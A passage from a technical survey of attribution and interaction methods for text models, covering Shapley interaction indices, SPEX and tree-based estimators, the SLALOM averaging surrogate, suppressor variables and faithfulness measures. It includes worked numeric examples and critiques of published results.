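| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Faith-Shap | +0.50 | −1.50 | −3.00 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | +0.75 | −1.50 | −2.25 |

The Shapley interaction index, the oldest of the four, keeps the ordinary Shapley values and adds a value for each pair of words. The ordinary values already account for the whole change in the prediction, so the two sets of values together don't sum to it.

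*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restored that sum. In this index, a word's value is its effect in an otherwise empty text. A pair's value is the interaction between its two words in the presence of the words that precede both in a random order, averaged over such orders. This preserves the individual effects exactly, which are zero here, and assigns all interactions among three or more words to the pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs' values then reflect more than pairwise interactions. Allowing groups larger than pairs reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer.

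Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this favors the largest sets too much. They add a term for every pair of words to KernelSHAP's surrogate model. Faith-Shap values are the coefficients that fit best under KernelSHAP's weights when the surrogate must match the model's output exactly for the empty and full texts. Faith-Banzhaf weights all versions of the text equally and doesn't require either match, so its values need not sum to the total.

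The indices that fit better give individual values that no longer show what each word does alone. Faith-Shap gives "functional" +0.50 although the word never raises any prediction. The positive values compensate for the pairwise terms, which are too negative when only two of the words are present. Shapley-Taylor is the right index for finding out what "functional" does alone, while either of the Faith indices is better for predicting the output for other selections of words.

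The disagreement disappears if the model has no interactions among three or more phrases. Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf then all return the Möbius terms. In that case the model is a generalized additive model, a sum of functions that each depend on one input or, in the extended form, on a small group. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) showed that, in general, Shapley values with interaction terms up to size k recover a generalized additive model whose terms each involve at most k inputs. Ordinary Shapley values are the case k = 1, so they describe a model completely only if it is additive in the phrases.

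The choice of replacements for removed words still affects the result. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), the Shapley-Taylor index is guaranteed to assign no effect to an input the function doesn't use if replacements are drawn independently of the remaining inputs, but not if they are drawn to fit those inputs, as when BERT fills in a masked word.

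One can also choose which interactions to measure in advance. PolySHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues, extends Faith-Shap to any chosen set of interaction terms. An average film's reviews contain about 3.4 million pairs of words but only 2,604 adjacent pairs, so a surrogate limited to adjacent pairs is far easier to fit. It would capture the interaction in "never fails" but miss interactions between phrases in different paragraphs.

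All these indices treat a pair as symmetric. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, instead measure how much the presence of word j changes the attribution of word i. If the attribution is a Shapley value, this change is the same in both directions and equals half the pair's Shapley-Taylor value. With methods based on gradients or attention, the two directions can differ, but the asymmetry comes from the attribution method and need not be a property of the model's outputs.

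### SPEX

Enumerating every interaction works for texts of up to about 20 parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000 parts by assuming that only a few interactions matter and searching for those directly.

Kang and colleagues use the running example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a sentiment model scores this sentence +3, and scores it +1 without "never" and "fails", −1 with only "never" and −1 with only "fails". Each word alone lowers the score by 2. The interaction is the score with both words, minus the two scores with only one, plus the score with neither, which gives 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. The Shapley value adds half of this interaction to each word's individual effect, giving −2 + 3 = +1, so both words appear to be praise. These scores are invented, but Kang and colleagues report the same pattern. Single-word methods give "never" and "fails" positive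 scores, while SPEX identifies the double negative. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that a network needs fixing if negation doesn't show up as an interaction.

SPEX uses Fourier coefficients rather than Möbius terms:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ_S (−1)^|S ∩ T| · f(S)

The sum covers all versions S of the text, adding the prediction when S contains an even number of the words in T and subtracting it when the number is odd. In the toy review with two words, the coefficient is −0.4 for "sequel", −0.1 for "flick" and −0.1 for the pair. Multiplying a single word's coefficient by −2 gives its Banzhaf value, which is 0.8 for "sequel" and 0.2 for "flick". Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction of −0.4.

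Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier form because it doesn't amplify small errors. A Möbius term for five words adds and subtracts 32 predictions, so independent errors of 0.1 in each prediction combine into an error of nearly 0.6. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so errors tend to cancel.

Nobody can run all 2ⁿ versions, so SPEX selects them by the following scheme:

1. Give every word a random eight-bit code. The codes determine 256 masks, in which words with the same code are present or absent together.
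2. Run the model on these masks and apply a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. This yields 256 numbers, each the sum of a great many coefficients F(T). If only a few coefficients are large, many of the sums will contain just one of them.
3. Find out which words that coefficient belongs to by repeating the 256 masks with certain words flipped from present to absent or the reverse. The sum changes sign if the set T includes an odd number of the flipped words. Flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 words. SPEX flips groups taken from an error-correcting code, and 55 repetitions are enough.
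4. Decode the pattern of signs to get T. In the basic decoder, success is guaranteed if the number of words in T plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.
5. Subtract the coefficient from every sum that contains it, which may leave another large coefficient isolated, and continue until nothing more can be decoded.

SPEX does this with three independent sets of codes. For 1,000 words, this takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs of the model, or 2,688 with four-bit codes. The recovered coefficients form a surrogate model, from which one can calculate any of the indices above.

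Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with a DistilBERT sentiment model, and on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP with a small Llama model. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage. The film reviews are closest to text regression, because the output was the raw score for the positive class. The measure of success was

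R² = 1 − (squared error of the surrogate) / (squared deviation of the outputs from their mean)

over 10,000 new random masks per text. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on always predicting the mean.

| Data | Parts per text | Coefficients found | R², SPEX | R², LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (words) | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews (words) | 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
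| Film reviews (words) | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP (words) | 128–255 | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| DROP (words) | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Kang and colleagues report a gain of up to 20 percent over single-word methods for long inputs. That matches the result for the longest reviews, 0.71 compared with 0.59, but some of the other gains are larger. On texts of 8 to 15 parts, a Faith-Banzhaf surrogate with all sets of up to four parts did about as well as SPEX. It scored 1.00 on reviews and 0.84 on HotpotQA, where SPEX scored 0.87.

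These R² scores measure how well the surrogate predicts the model's response to reviews with about half their words removed. A random mask keeps each word with probability one half, so a 1,000-word review almost always retains between 450 and 550 words. SPEX learns from such versions and is tested on them, so a high R² doesn't show that the surrogate can predict the response to the unaltered review, which is unlike any of them.

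In one case study, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the trolley is heading away from the five people and nobody needs to pull the lever. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in only 11.8 percent of 1,000 trials. SPEX found negative effects for many words in the closing sentence, which says that the person at the lever hasn't stretched, and a sizable interaction among the words "you haven't yet". Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 percent, even though the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. This confirms that the sentence lowers accuracy, but deleting all of it can't show how much the three-word interaction contributes.

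### Estimators that need fewer runs

Tens of thousands of runs per text is too many for a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the runs. It runs the language model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output. Gradient-boosted trees are sums of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, which takes no further runs of the language model, and keeps the largest. Keeping about 200 preserved nearly all the accuracy.

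The saving in total computing time was about threefold for the DistilBERT sentiment model and fivefold for a larger model that matches images with captions. On average, R² was 15 to 25 percent higher than for a Lasso surrogate with single-word terms. With the same limited number of runs, SPEX often did worse than the Lasso. The film reviews in these tests had 256 to 512 words.

A decision tree splits on one word at a time, so it finds an interaction most easily if the words involved also matter separately. Butler and colleagues found that they usually do. They took the sets of words with the largest coefficients and dropped one word from each. In more than 80 percent of cases, the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest.

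That result is partly a property of Fourier coefficients. The toy model for "scary" and "for children" has no individual effects in Möbius terms, but its Fourier coefficients are 1 for each phrase and −1 for the pair. Whenever a model responds only to a complete set of words, every subset has a coefficient of the same size. So the finding is only weak evidence about whether words matter alone, though it justifies using trees. The trees did poorly in simulations with ten random five-word coefficients and none for their subsets.

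*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) introduced ProxySHAP. Like ProxySPEX, it fits trees, but it calculates Shapley or Banzhaf interactions directly from them instead of through Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as 4ᵈ for trees of depth d, or about a million per tree at depth 10. ProxySHAP needs one pass through the trees for each interaction. When explaining a model that compares images and captions, its basic form took about a tenth as long as ProxySPEX.

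Thies and colleagues compared estimators on 54 datasets, including tables, text and images. For the same number of runs, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. They did not report how many fewer runs ProxySHAP needs to reach the same error. Many of the models they explained for tabular data were boosted trees, which favors a method based on trees, but the advantage also held for neural networks. A plain linear surrogate with interaction terms was sometimes more accurate than ProxySHAP when the number of terms was manageable.

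ProxySHAP can also use the sampled runs to estimate the trees' errors and add a correction. For interactions of up to k phrases in a text of n phrases, the correction's variance grows roughly as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 phrases or when the runs far outnumber nᵏ⁻¹. For triples in a text of 1,000 words, the second condition requires far more than a million runs, so ProxySHAP has to use the uncorrected trees for long texts.

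### Is the number of interactions really small?

Direct checks have used short inputs, because running a model on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an n-word input is feasible only when n is small. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3 to 5 percent of interactions closely reproduced a language model's outputs for all of these versions. For ten words, 3 percent of the 1,024 interactions is about 31, but for 20 words it would be more than 31,000. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports similarly steep declines in interaction strength across a dozen pairings of models and datasets, including Qwen3-8B on financial text.

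The number of terms needed to describe an effect depends on the kind of terms allowed. If a review contains ten copies of "sequel", and keeping one or more of them raises the forecast by $1 million in total, the Möbius decomposition has 1,023 non-zero terms, each plus or minus $1 million. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* also allows "or" terms, which apply when at least one word of a set is present, so one term covers all ten copies. SPEX would probably miss this effect, because only one random mask in 1,024 removes every copy.

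*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument, listing three conditions that together guarantee sparsity: the model has no interactions among very large sets of words, its average output rises as more of the input is revealed, and its output stays fairly stable under masking. The second condition is natural for a classifier's confidence in its own answer, but a revenue forecast or a reward may just as well fall as more of the text is revealed, or rise and then fall.

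Even when all three conditions hold, there can be too many coefficients to find, because "sparse" only means few compared with 2ⁿ. For example, a model that adds up 2,600 equally weak cues, one for each word of an average film's reviews, has no interactions and meets every condition. But in SPEX, each of the 256 sums would contain about ten of the 2,600 coefficients, so almost none would be isolated and the decoding would fail. Longer codes would fix this but would require hundreds of thousands of runs. ProxySPEX, if it kept 200 coefficients, could account for at most 8 percent of the variation in the output. Yet removing one word at a time would measure every cue exactly in 2,601 runs.

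SPEX's results are consistent with something like this happening in real reviews. Between the shortest reviews and the longest, the number of coefficients it found fell from 370 to 82, and R² fell from 1.00 to 0.71. Kang and colleagues read the small counts as evidence of sparsity, but a method that can recover only strong, isolated coefficients will return few of them whether or not the effects are sparse. The unexplained 29 percent of the variation in the longest reviews may come from many weak cues. To check a particular document, one can fit a ridge regression with one term per word to the same runs and compare how well it and the sparse surrogate predict the output on new masks. Ridge regression keeps weak terms, unlike the Lasso, so if it predicts better than the sparse surrogate, the sparsity assumption has failed for that document.

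## How do phrase attributions compare with the coefficients of a linear model?

Attributions can differ from the coefficients of a linear model even when the model under study is linear, though people often judge attributions by whether they resemble such coefficients. Suppose a model counts single words and pairs of adjacent words, with a weight of 0.1 for "very", −0.3 for "not very", 0.5 for "very good", −0.8 for "not good" and zero for everything else. The text "not very good" contains the first three, so it scores 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.3.

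| Measure | Effect of "very" |
|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.1 |
| Masking the word | 0.3 |
| Deleting the word | 1.1 |
| Shapley value, with masks | 0.20 |
| Shapley value, with deletion | 0.47 |

Masking "very" also removes the two pairs that contain it. This leaves no weighted features, so the score falls from 0.3 to zero and the attribution is 0.3. Deleting "very" removes the same three features but also brings "not" and "good" together. The new pair contributes −0.8 to the score, so the attribution is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. The Shapley values are lower than the attributions from the corresponding single removals because they also average over versions of the text in which "not" or "good" is already missing.

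The model is linear in its counts but not additive in the words, because the weight of a pair is an interaction between two words. If the model used only single words, and masks had no weight of their own, all five numbers would be 0.1. The coefficient of "very" is its effect with all other counts held fixed. No edit to this text can isolate that effect, but Bitvai and Cohn's procedure of zeroing one phrase's input would. Deleting the word measures the effect that matters to a writer who is thinking of dropping it.

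### LIME on a linear model

Many linear text models use TF-IDF values (term frequency–inverse document frequency) instead of plain counts. These give more weight to words that are frequent in the text but rare in the collection. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyze, the value of word j is

φⱼ = mⱼvⱼ / √(Σₖ mₖ²vₖ²), with vⱼ = log[(N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)] + 1

where mⱼ is the word's count in the text, N is the number of documents in the collection and Nⱼ is the number that contain the word. The denominator scales the values so that their squares sum to 1.

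For a linear model with coefficients λⱼ on these values, they find that LIME returns about

1.36 · λⱼ · φⱼ

The factor 1.36 arises because LIME's word deletions shrink the denominator, which raises the values of the remaining words. Samples that still contain a given word have lost, on average, about a third of the sum of squares, which multiplies the word's value by 1/√(2/3), or 1.22. Samples that still contain two given words have lost about a quarter, for a factor of 1.15. The least-squares fit combines these as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36. Plain counts of single words are not rescaled, so both factors are 1 and LIME returns the coefficient times the count.

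The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth (so that all samples have equal weight), many samples, and many distinct words, none of which dominates the text. It also assumes that LIME reports every word instead of selecting a few. In tests on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words, the formula also matched LIME's output well at the default bandwidth of 0.25. With a bandwidth of 0.05, or with only 50 samples, it overestimated the size of LIME's coefficients.

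The factor is the same for every word, so it changes the size of the attributions but not their ranking. Deleting one word from a long text barely changes the denominator, so single removal gives roughly λⱼφⱼ, and LIME's number is about a third larger. The rescaling can also give a nonzero attribution to a word whose coefficient is zero. Suppose such a word has a TF-IDF value of 0.2, and the other words add up to a prediction of 2. Deleting the word multiplies the other values by 1/√0.96, which raises the prediction to 2.04, so the word gets an attribution of −0.04.

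For words with small coefficients, such side effects could determine the sign. Mardaoui and Garreau do not say which model they were explaining, so it is unclear whether these side effects explain why the sign of "came" depended on the bandwidth.

### Why a transformer is not a sum of word weights

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer without information about word positions can't represent an additive model. The proof uses a text that repeats one word, such as "perfect", k times:

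1. An additive model with weight w for "perfect" and a constant b must output b + kw.
2. In the transformer, every copy of the word starts with the same vector. All copies therefore get the same attention score, and because attention weights sum to one, each gets a weight of 1/k.
3. The attention step averages k identical vectors, and the result is that same vector, whatever k is.
4. The rest of the layer then has the same input for every k, and all copies leave the layer with identical vectors. The argument repeats for the next layer.
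5. The output is the same for one copy as for two, so b + w = b + 2w, and w must be zero.

The argument also applies to models with several attention heads, models in which tokens attend only to earlier tokens, and additive models whose weights depend on a word's position. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend on the first token alone.

Real transformers do receive position information. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of practical size still couldn't undo the averaging, because there are far more possible texts than it can represent separately. This argument isn't convincing, because a network can add up the words in a text without storing each text separately. If it can compute the number of tokens from their positions, it can recover the sum by multiplying the average by that number, which ordinary layers can approximate over a limited range of lengths.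 BERT also puts a special token at the start of every text, so a real input never consists of identical tokens. The claim about practical models therefore depends on experiments.

In their main experiment, Leemann and colleagues gave ten words fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", 0.6 for "good", 0 for "movie" and −1.5 for "worst". They generated texts of about 15 random words and labelled each one positive or negative, with the log odds of a positive label equal to the sum of the weights, so the true relationship was exactly additive. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts and then tested them on "perfect" repeated several times. The log odds should rise by 1.5 with each copy. Simple fully connected networks came close to this, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, however many layers they had.

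Unlike these test texts, the training texts almost never had only one or two words or repeated a single word throughout. An additive surrogate with one weight per word did much better on 10,000 new texts of the same kind as the training texts, with a mean squared error between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the transformer. The published weights and word frequencies imply that the variance of the true log odds is about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs varied by a similar amount, the additive surrogate explained more than 90 percent of the variation. These texts varied little in length, so an average of the word weights was nearly proportional to their sum.

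### A surrogate with two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that averages instead of adding. They call it SLALOM, the softmax-linked additive log odds model. Each token t has a value v(t), which is the output for a text containing only that token, and an importance s(t), which determines its weight relative to other tokens:

F = Σᵢ αᵢ · v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

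Adding a constant to every importance changes nothing, so the method holds their sum constant. The formula works for any numerical output, including a revenue forecast.

In one example, a four-layer BERT scored both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5, "worst" at −2.6, and "worst perfect" at 0.0. SLALOM with equal importances predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect". An additive model, even with separate weights for each position, can score "perfect" and "perfect perfect" the same only if "perfect" has a weight of zero in the second position, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect".

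Under SLALOM, removing token i changes the output by

F(N) − F(N∖{i}) = [αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)] · (v(tᵢ) − F(N))

A word of praise can therefore lower the score of a text that is already more positive than the word. If the text scores 2.0 and "good" has a value of 1.0 and a weight of 0.1, the effect of "good" is −0.11. To rank tokens by a single number, Leemann and colleagues use v · exp(s), which they derive from the gradient of F, αᵢ(v(tᵢ) − F(N)). Their last step drops F(N), which matters unless the text scores near zero. In this example, v · exp(s) would be positive for "good", although the word lowers the score.

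SLALOM can be fitted in two ways. The efficient version runs the model on random pairs of tokens from the text, while the high-fidelity version runs it on copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted. The table compares both versions with other methods, with results averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the tokens.

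| Test | SLALOM, efficient | SLALOM, high-fidelity | LIME | SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with Naive Bayes, film reviews | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Deletion, film reviews | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Deletion, restaurant reviews | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Naive Bayes is an additive classifier that weights each word by the log of how much more often it occurs in positive reviews than in negative ones. Leemann and colleagues use these weights in place of the unknown correct answer. This is an odd standard for a paper about how transformers differ from additive models, and a correlation of 0.65 shows only that SLALOM's scores roughly follow word frequencies. The high-fidelity version, which they designed to predict the transformer's behavior best, agrees less with Naive Bayes than the efficient version does.

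The SLALOM paper measured fidelity by deleting up to ten random tokens from a text and using each method's scores to predict how much the output would change. High-fidelity SLALOM had up to 70 percent less squared error than the next best method, LRP. Part of this advantage may come from its training samples, which, like the test texts, lack only a few tokens. The samples used to fit LIME and SHAP also include texts with most of the words missing. Fitting a linear surrogate to the same lightly edited texts as SLALOM would show how much of the gain comes from SLALOM's formula.

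The deletion test removes the highest-ranked tokens one after another and measures how far the score for the predicted class falls. It uses only the order of the tokens, which is why SHAP ties with SLALOM on film reviews and beats it on restaurant reviews. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for three words do exactly as well as scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, although they predict changes ten times as large. An additive method like SHAP can therefore rank the words correctly even when its estimates of their effects are far too large or too small.

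SLALOM ignores word order, and its output always lies between the lowest and highest values of the words in the text. If "not" and "good" each score zero alone, SLALOM must also score "not good" as zero, so it can't represent the −0.8 in the first example of this section. Repeating a whole text doesn't change SLALOM's output, so SLALOM is unsuitable for a reward model that favors longer replies. Leemann and colleagues themselves advise against using it for models that are close to linear and note that it does not cover the meaning of phrases.

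### What the theorem means for a single document

The theorem concerns all possible texts, whereas LIME and SHAP approximate the model only on altered versions of one text. A model that is not additive in general may still be nearly additive on those versions. For example, if all words in a SLALOM have the same importance, the output is the plain average of their values. If each removed word is replaced by a mask token with that same importance, the length stays fixed at n and the output is the sum of the values divided by n, which is exactly additive. The theorem's proof doesn't apply here because it compares texts of different lengths.

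With deletion, the error depends on how much text is missing. In the same model, deleting m of n words changes the output by (n − 1)/(n − m) times the sum of the separate effects. In a 200-word text, the joint effect is about 5 percent larger than the sum when 10 words are deleted and about twice as large when 100 are deleted. An additive explanation can therefore be accurate for small edits but poor for texts with half their words removed, which LIME and SHAP also use. It can become inaccurate after far fewer deletions when a few words have most of the importance.

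Shapley values are averages of measured effects, so they are well defined whether or not the model is additive. But the theorem implies that adding them up may not correctly predict the effect of deleting several words at once. One can check these predictions for a particular document by deleting random groups of words and comparing the measured changes with the predicted ones.

### One number for all documents

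If a linear model is additive in the phrases, its coefficients describe how it will treat any text. Attributions for a thousand documents may not hold for the next one, because a new combination of words can produce a new effect. A linear model would need a separate feature for each relevant combination of words to reproduce a change of sign like that of "13-year" in Bitvai and Cohn's film reviews, and someone would first have to know which combinations matter.

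Coefficients from ordinary least squares also come with standard errors, which estimate how much each coefficient would vary across training samples. An attribution by single removal has no such error, because it is an exact measurement of one fitted model. Running LIME with more samples reduces only the noise from LIME's own sampling. To find out how much an attribution depends on the training data, one has to retrain the network on resampled documents and measure the effect again each time.

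The linear model's advantage here is smaller for text. The usual formulas require more documents than features, and Joshi and colleagues' model of film revenue had far more phrases than training films. Penalties make such a model workable, but they also shrink coefficients toward zero and select features using the same data, which invalidates the formulas. Resampling is therefore the practical option for linear models too, though they are much faster to refit than neural models.

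### Correlated words

Words that occur together make coefficients unstable. In ordinary regression with two features whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. When ρ = 0.99, the variance is about 50 times as large and the standard error about seven times as large. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, say that high correlations, noise and the large number of inputs make linear models of brain activity hard to interpret. Models of word counts have the same three problems.

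Suppose "sequel" and "franchise" occur equally often in every training review, and together they are worth $2 million. Coefficients of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all fit the data equally well. The Lasso penalty, which adds up absolute values, is 2 in each case, so the choice depends on the fitting algorithm. If the two counts differ slightly, the word the Lasso keeps depends on chance variation in the sample. The ridge penalty, which adds up squares, is 4 for the first two options and 2 for the third, so ridge regression gives the words equal coefficients.

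Attributions don't remove this arbitrariness. If the Lasso has kept "sequel", deleting it lowers the forecast by $2 million and deleting "franchise" changes nothing, which is correct for that model. Two neural networks trained from different random starting points can differ in the same way. Filling gaps with words that fit the rest of the text can make the result less dependent on the particular model. If "franchise" always implies "sequel", Shapley values computed this way give each word $1 million, whichever word the model uses, so they also credit a word that the model ignores.

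### Suppressor variables

A word can have a large coefficient without being related to the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the quantity to predict and d is unrelated to it. Since x₁ − x₂ equals s, the best weights are 1 and −1. Here x₂ is a suppressor variable, which improves the prediction only by removing the noise d from x₁.

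Suppose that a film's revenue depends on how much critics like it, and that critics also differ in how freely they use strong words. The count of "great" reflects both, while the count of "very" reflects only the writing habit. Subtracting the count of "very" from the count of "great" gives a perfect forecast, so "very" gets a coefficient of −1, although critics use it just as often for hits as for flops. Its weight can even be larger in magnitude than that of "great". If the habit adds three uses of "great" for every "very", the general formula in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives weights of 1 for "great" and −3 for "very".

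*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) builds on examples that Haufe and others published in 2014, and points out that LIME, Shapley values, gradients and several other methods also give credit to suppressors. Gradients do so because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes. Removal gives the same result, since deleting a "very" raises the forecast by one unit.

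Haufe and colleagues propose that a non-zero attribution should imply a statistical association between the feature and the outcome, and they consider methods without this property unfit for most of their common uses. The −1 would mislead a studio that wants to learn which words accompany high revenue, but not someone who wants to know how this model will respond to an edited review, because deleting "very" raises the forecast. In the data, a critic who writes more freely raises both counts and leaves the forecast unchanged, but an edit can change one count without the other.

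For linear models, the 2014 work also offers a remedy. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, a study that decodes speech from brain signals, uses it to find out which brain areas contribute. For a model with one output, the formula reduces to

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

where ŷ is the prediction. In the film example, this gives 1 for "great" and 0 for "very", as desired. But if the Lasso has kept "sequel" and dropped "franchise", the formula gives "franchise" as much credit as "sequel", since both rise and fall with the forecast. It describes how words and predictions vary together in a collection of documents, and it can't predict the effect of an edit. Haufe and colleagues cite recent extensions of the approach to non-linear models.

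### Why neither number is a causal effect on the outcome

A regression coefficient can estimate a causal effect if the model includes everything that influences both the feature and the outcome. Text regression rarely comes close to meeting this condition. For example, when a model predicts a film's revenue from its reviews, the film's budget and audience affect both the revenue and what critics write.

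Editing the text is an experiment only on the model, and Haufe and colleagues compare it to treating a symptom. If a disease produces a symptom, a model can predict the disease from it, and removing the symptom from the patient's record will lower the predicted risk without curing the patient. To learn whether a phrase affects readers or buyers, researchers would have to vary it, preferably at random, in texts that people see, and observe what they do. When the model's output is what matters, as when developers train a chatbot to earn a higher reward, the edit does measure a causal effect on the reward, but not on the reply's quality.

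### Accuracy and readability

People usually accept a model without readable coefficients because it predicts better. When Bitvai and Cohn replaced the non-linear functions in their network with linear ones, it no longer predicted film revenue better than the linear model. The network's advantage thus came from its non-linearity, which also prevents a phrase from having a single coefficient.

There are options in between. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, use a language model to build an additive model called Aug-GAM. They run each n-gram through the language model separately to get a vector φ(xᵢ), add up the vectors of all the n-grams in the text, and fit a linear model to the sum. For regression, the prediction is

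ŷ = β + wᵀ Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)

The coefficient of n-gram i is the single number wᵀφ(xᵢ), so after training one can store all the coefficients in a table and stop using the language model.

A linear model has to estimate a separate coefficient for each n-gram, often from very few examples. In one dataset of sentences from financial news, 91 percent of three-word phrases appeared only once in the training data. Aug-GAM instead estimates one weight for each entry of the phrase vector, however many n-grams there are. Phrases with similar vectors get similar coefficients, and even a phrase that never occurred in training gets one. The table shows the percentage of test texts that each model classified correctly.

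| Data | N-gram counts | Aug-GAM | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 85.0 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 75.0 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 82.8 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.0 | 89.5 | 93.6 |

Aug-GAM closed between 43 and 60 percent of the gap between n-gram counts and BERT on the first three datasets, but only 11 percent on the tweets. Singh and colleagues took the vectors from copies of BERT fine-tuned on each dataset, so some of the gain may come from the fine-tuning. All of these tasks are classification, and the gap could be different when predicting revenue or rewards.

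They also tried using Aug-GAM only for the texts on which it was most confident and BERT for the rest. When each model handled half the texts, accuracy was on average only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone. A regression model doesn't produce a predicted probability that can be used to measure confidence, so it would need another way to identify the difficult texts, such as the disagreement between several fitted models.

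Haufe and colleagues consider the supposed tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability misleading, because even a simple model is ambiguous unless one knows how its inputs are related. Sparse models leave fewer features to examine, but any of these can still be a suppressor. This is a good argument against reading coefficients as facts about the world, but a weaker one against using them to understand the model itself, since a table of additive coefficients lets anyone reproduce every prediction exactly, which no set of attributions for a neural network does.

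Aug-GAM keeps this advantage, but its table can contain tens of thousands of phrases, and the vectors behind the coefficients are as opaque as the network that produced them. Its coefficients also differ from deletion effects whenever n-grams overlap or an edit creates new ones. For example, deleting "very" from "not very good" creates the pair "not good", and a model that uses pairs of words will apply a coefficient to it even if that pair never occurred in its training data.

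## How can one test whether an attribution reflects what the model uses?

An attribution can be convincing and still be wrong about what the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with the words that supposedly produced it. If those words look sensible but had no influence on the prediction, the explanation may do more harm than giving no explanation.

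A model can also rely on a word that a human annotator would not mark. In a collection of newsgroup posts that Poerner and colleagues used, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in a group about electronics. A classifier trained on these posts probably treats the name as a sign of electronics. One attribution method marked it as such, but the person who annotated the post did not.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment can't measure faithfulness, since anyone who already knew what the model used wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject testing whether an explanation helps people with a task as a measure of it. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, but the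 highlights wouldn't show how the model reached its prediction.

### Measures for a numerical output

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from work on classifiers, where the output is a probability between 0 and 1. A revenue forecast or a reward has no such limits, so a change of 2 means little without a scale. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, divide both measures by the effect of blanking out the whole text. Without their rule that sets negative values to zero, the same formulas work for regression:

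C(R) = [f(N) − f(N∖R)] / [f(N) − f(∅)]

S(R) = [f(R) − f(∅)] / [f(N) − f(∅)]

Here C is the share of the total effect that disappears when the phrases in R are removed, and S is the share that those phrases produce alone. High values are good for both. Adding a constant to every reward or changing the units affects neither. In the toy review, "sequel" has a C of 0.6 and an S of 1.0, and "flick" has a C of 0 and an S of 0.4.

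In any model, S − C is the negative of the interaction between R and the rest of the text, divided by the total effect, so C and S are always equal in an additive model. In the toy review, the gap of 0.4 for each word comes from the words being redundant. A low C with a high S may therefore reflect a repetitive text rather than a bad attribution.

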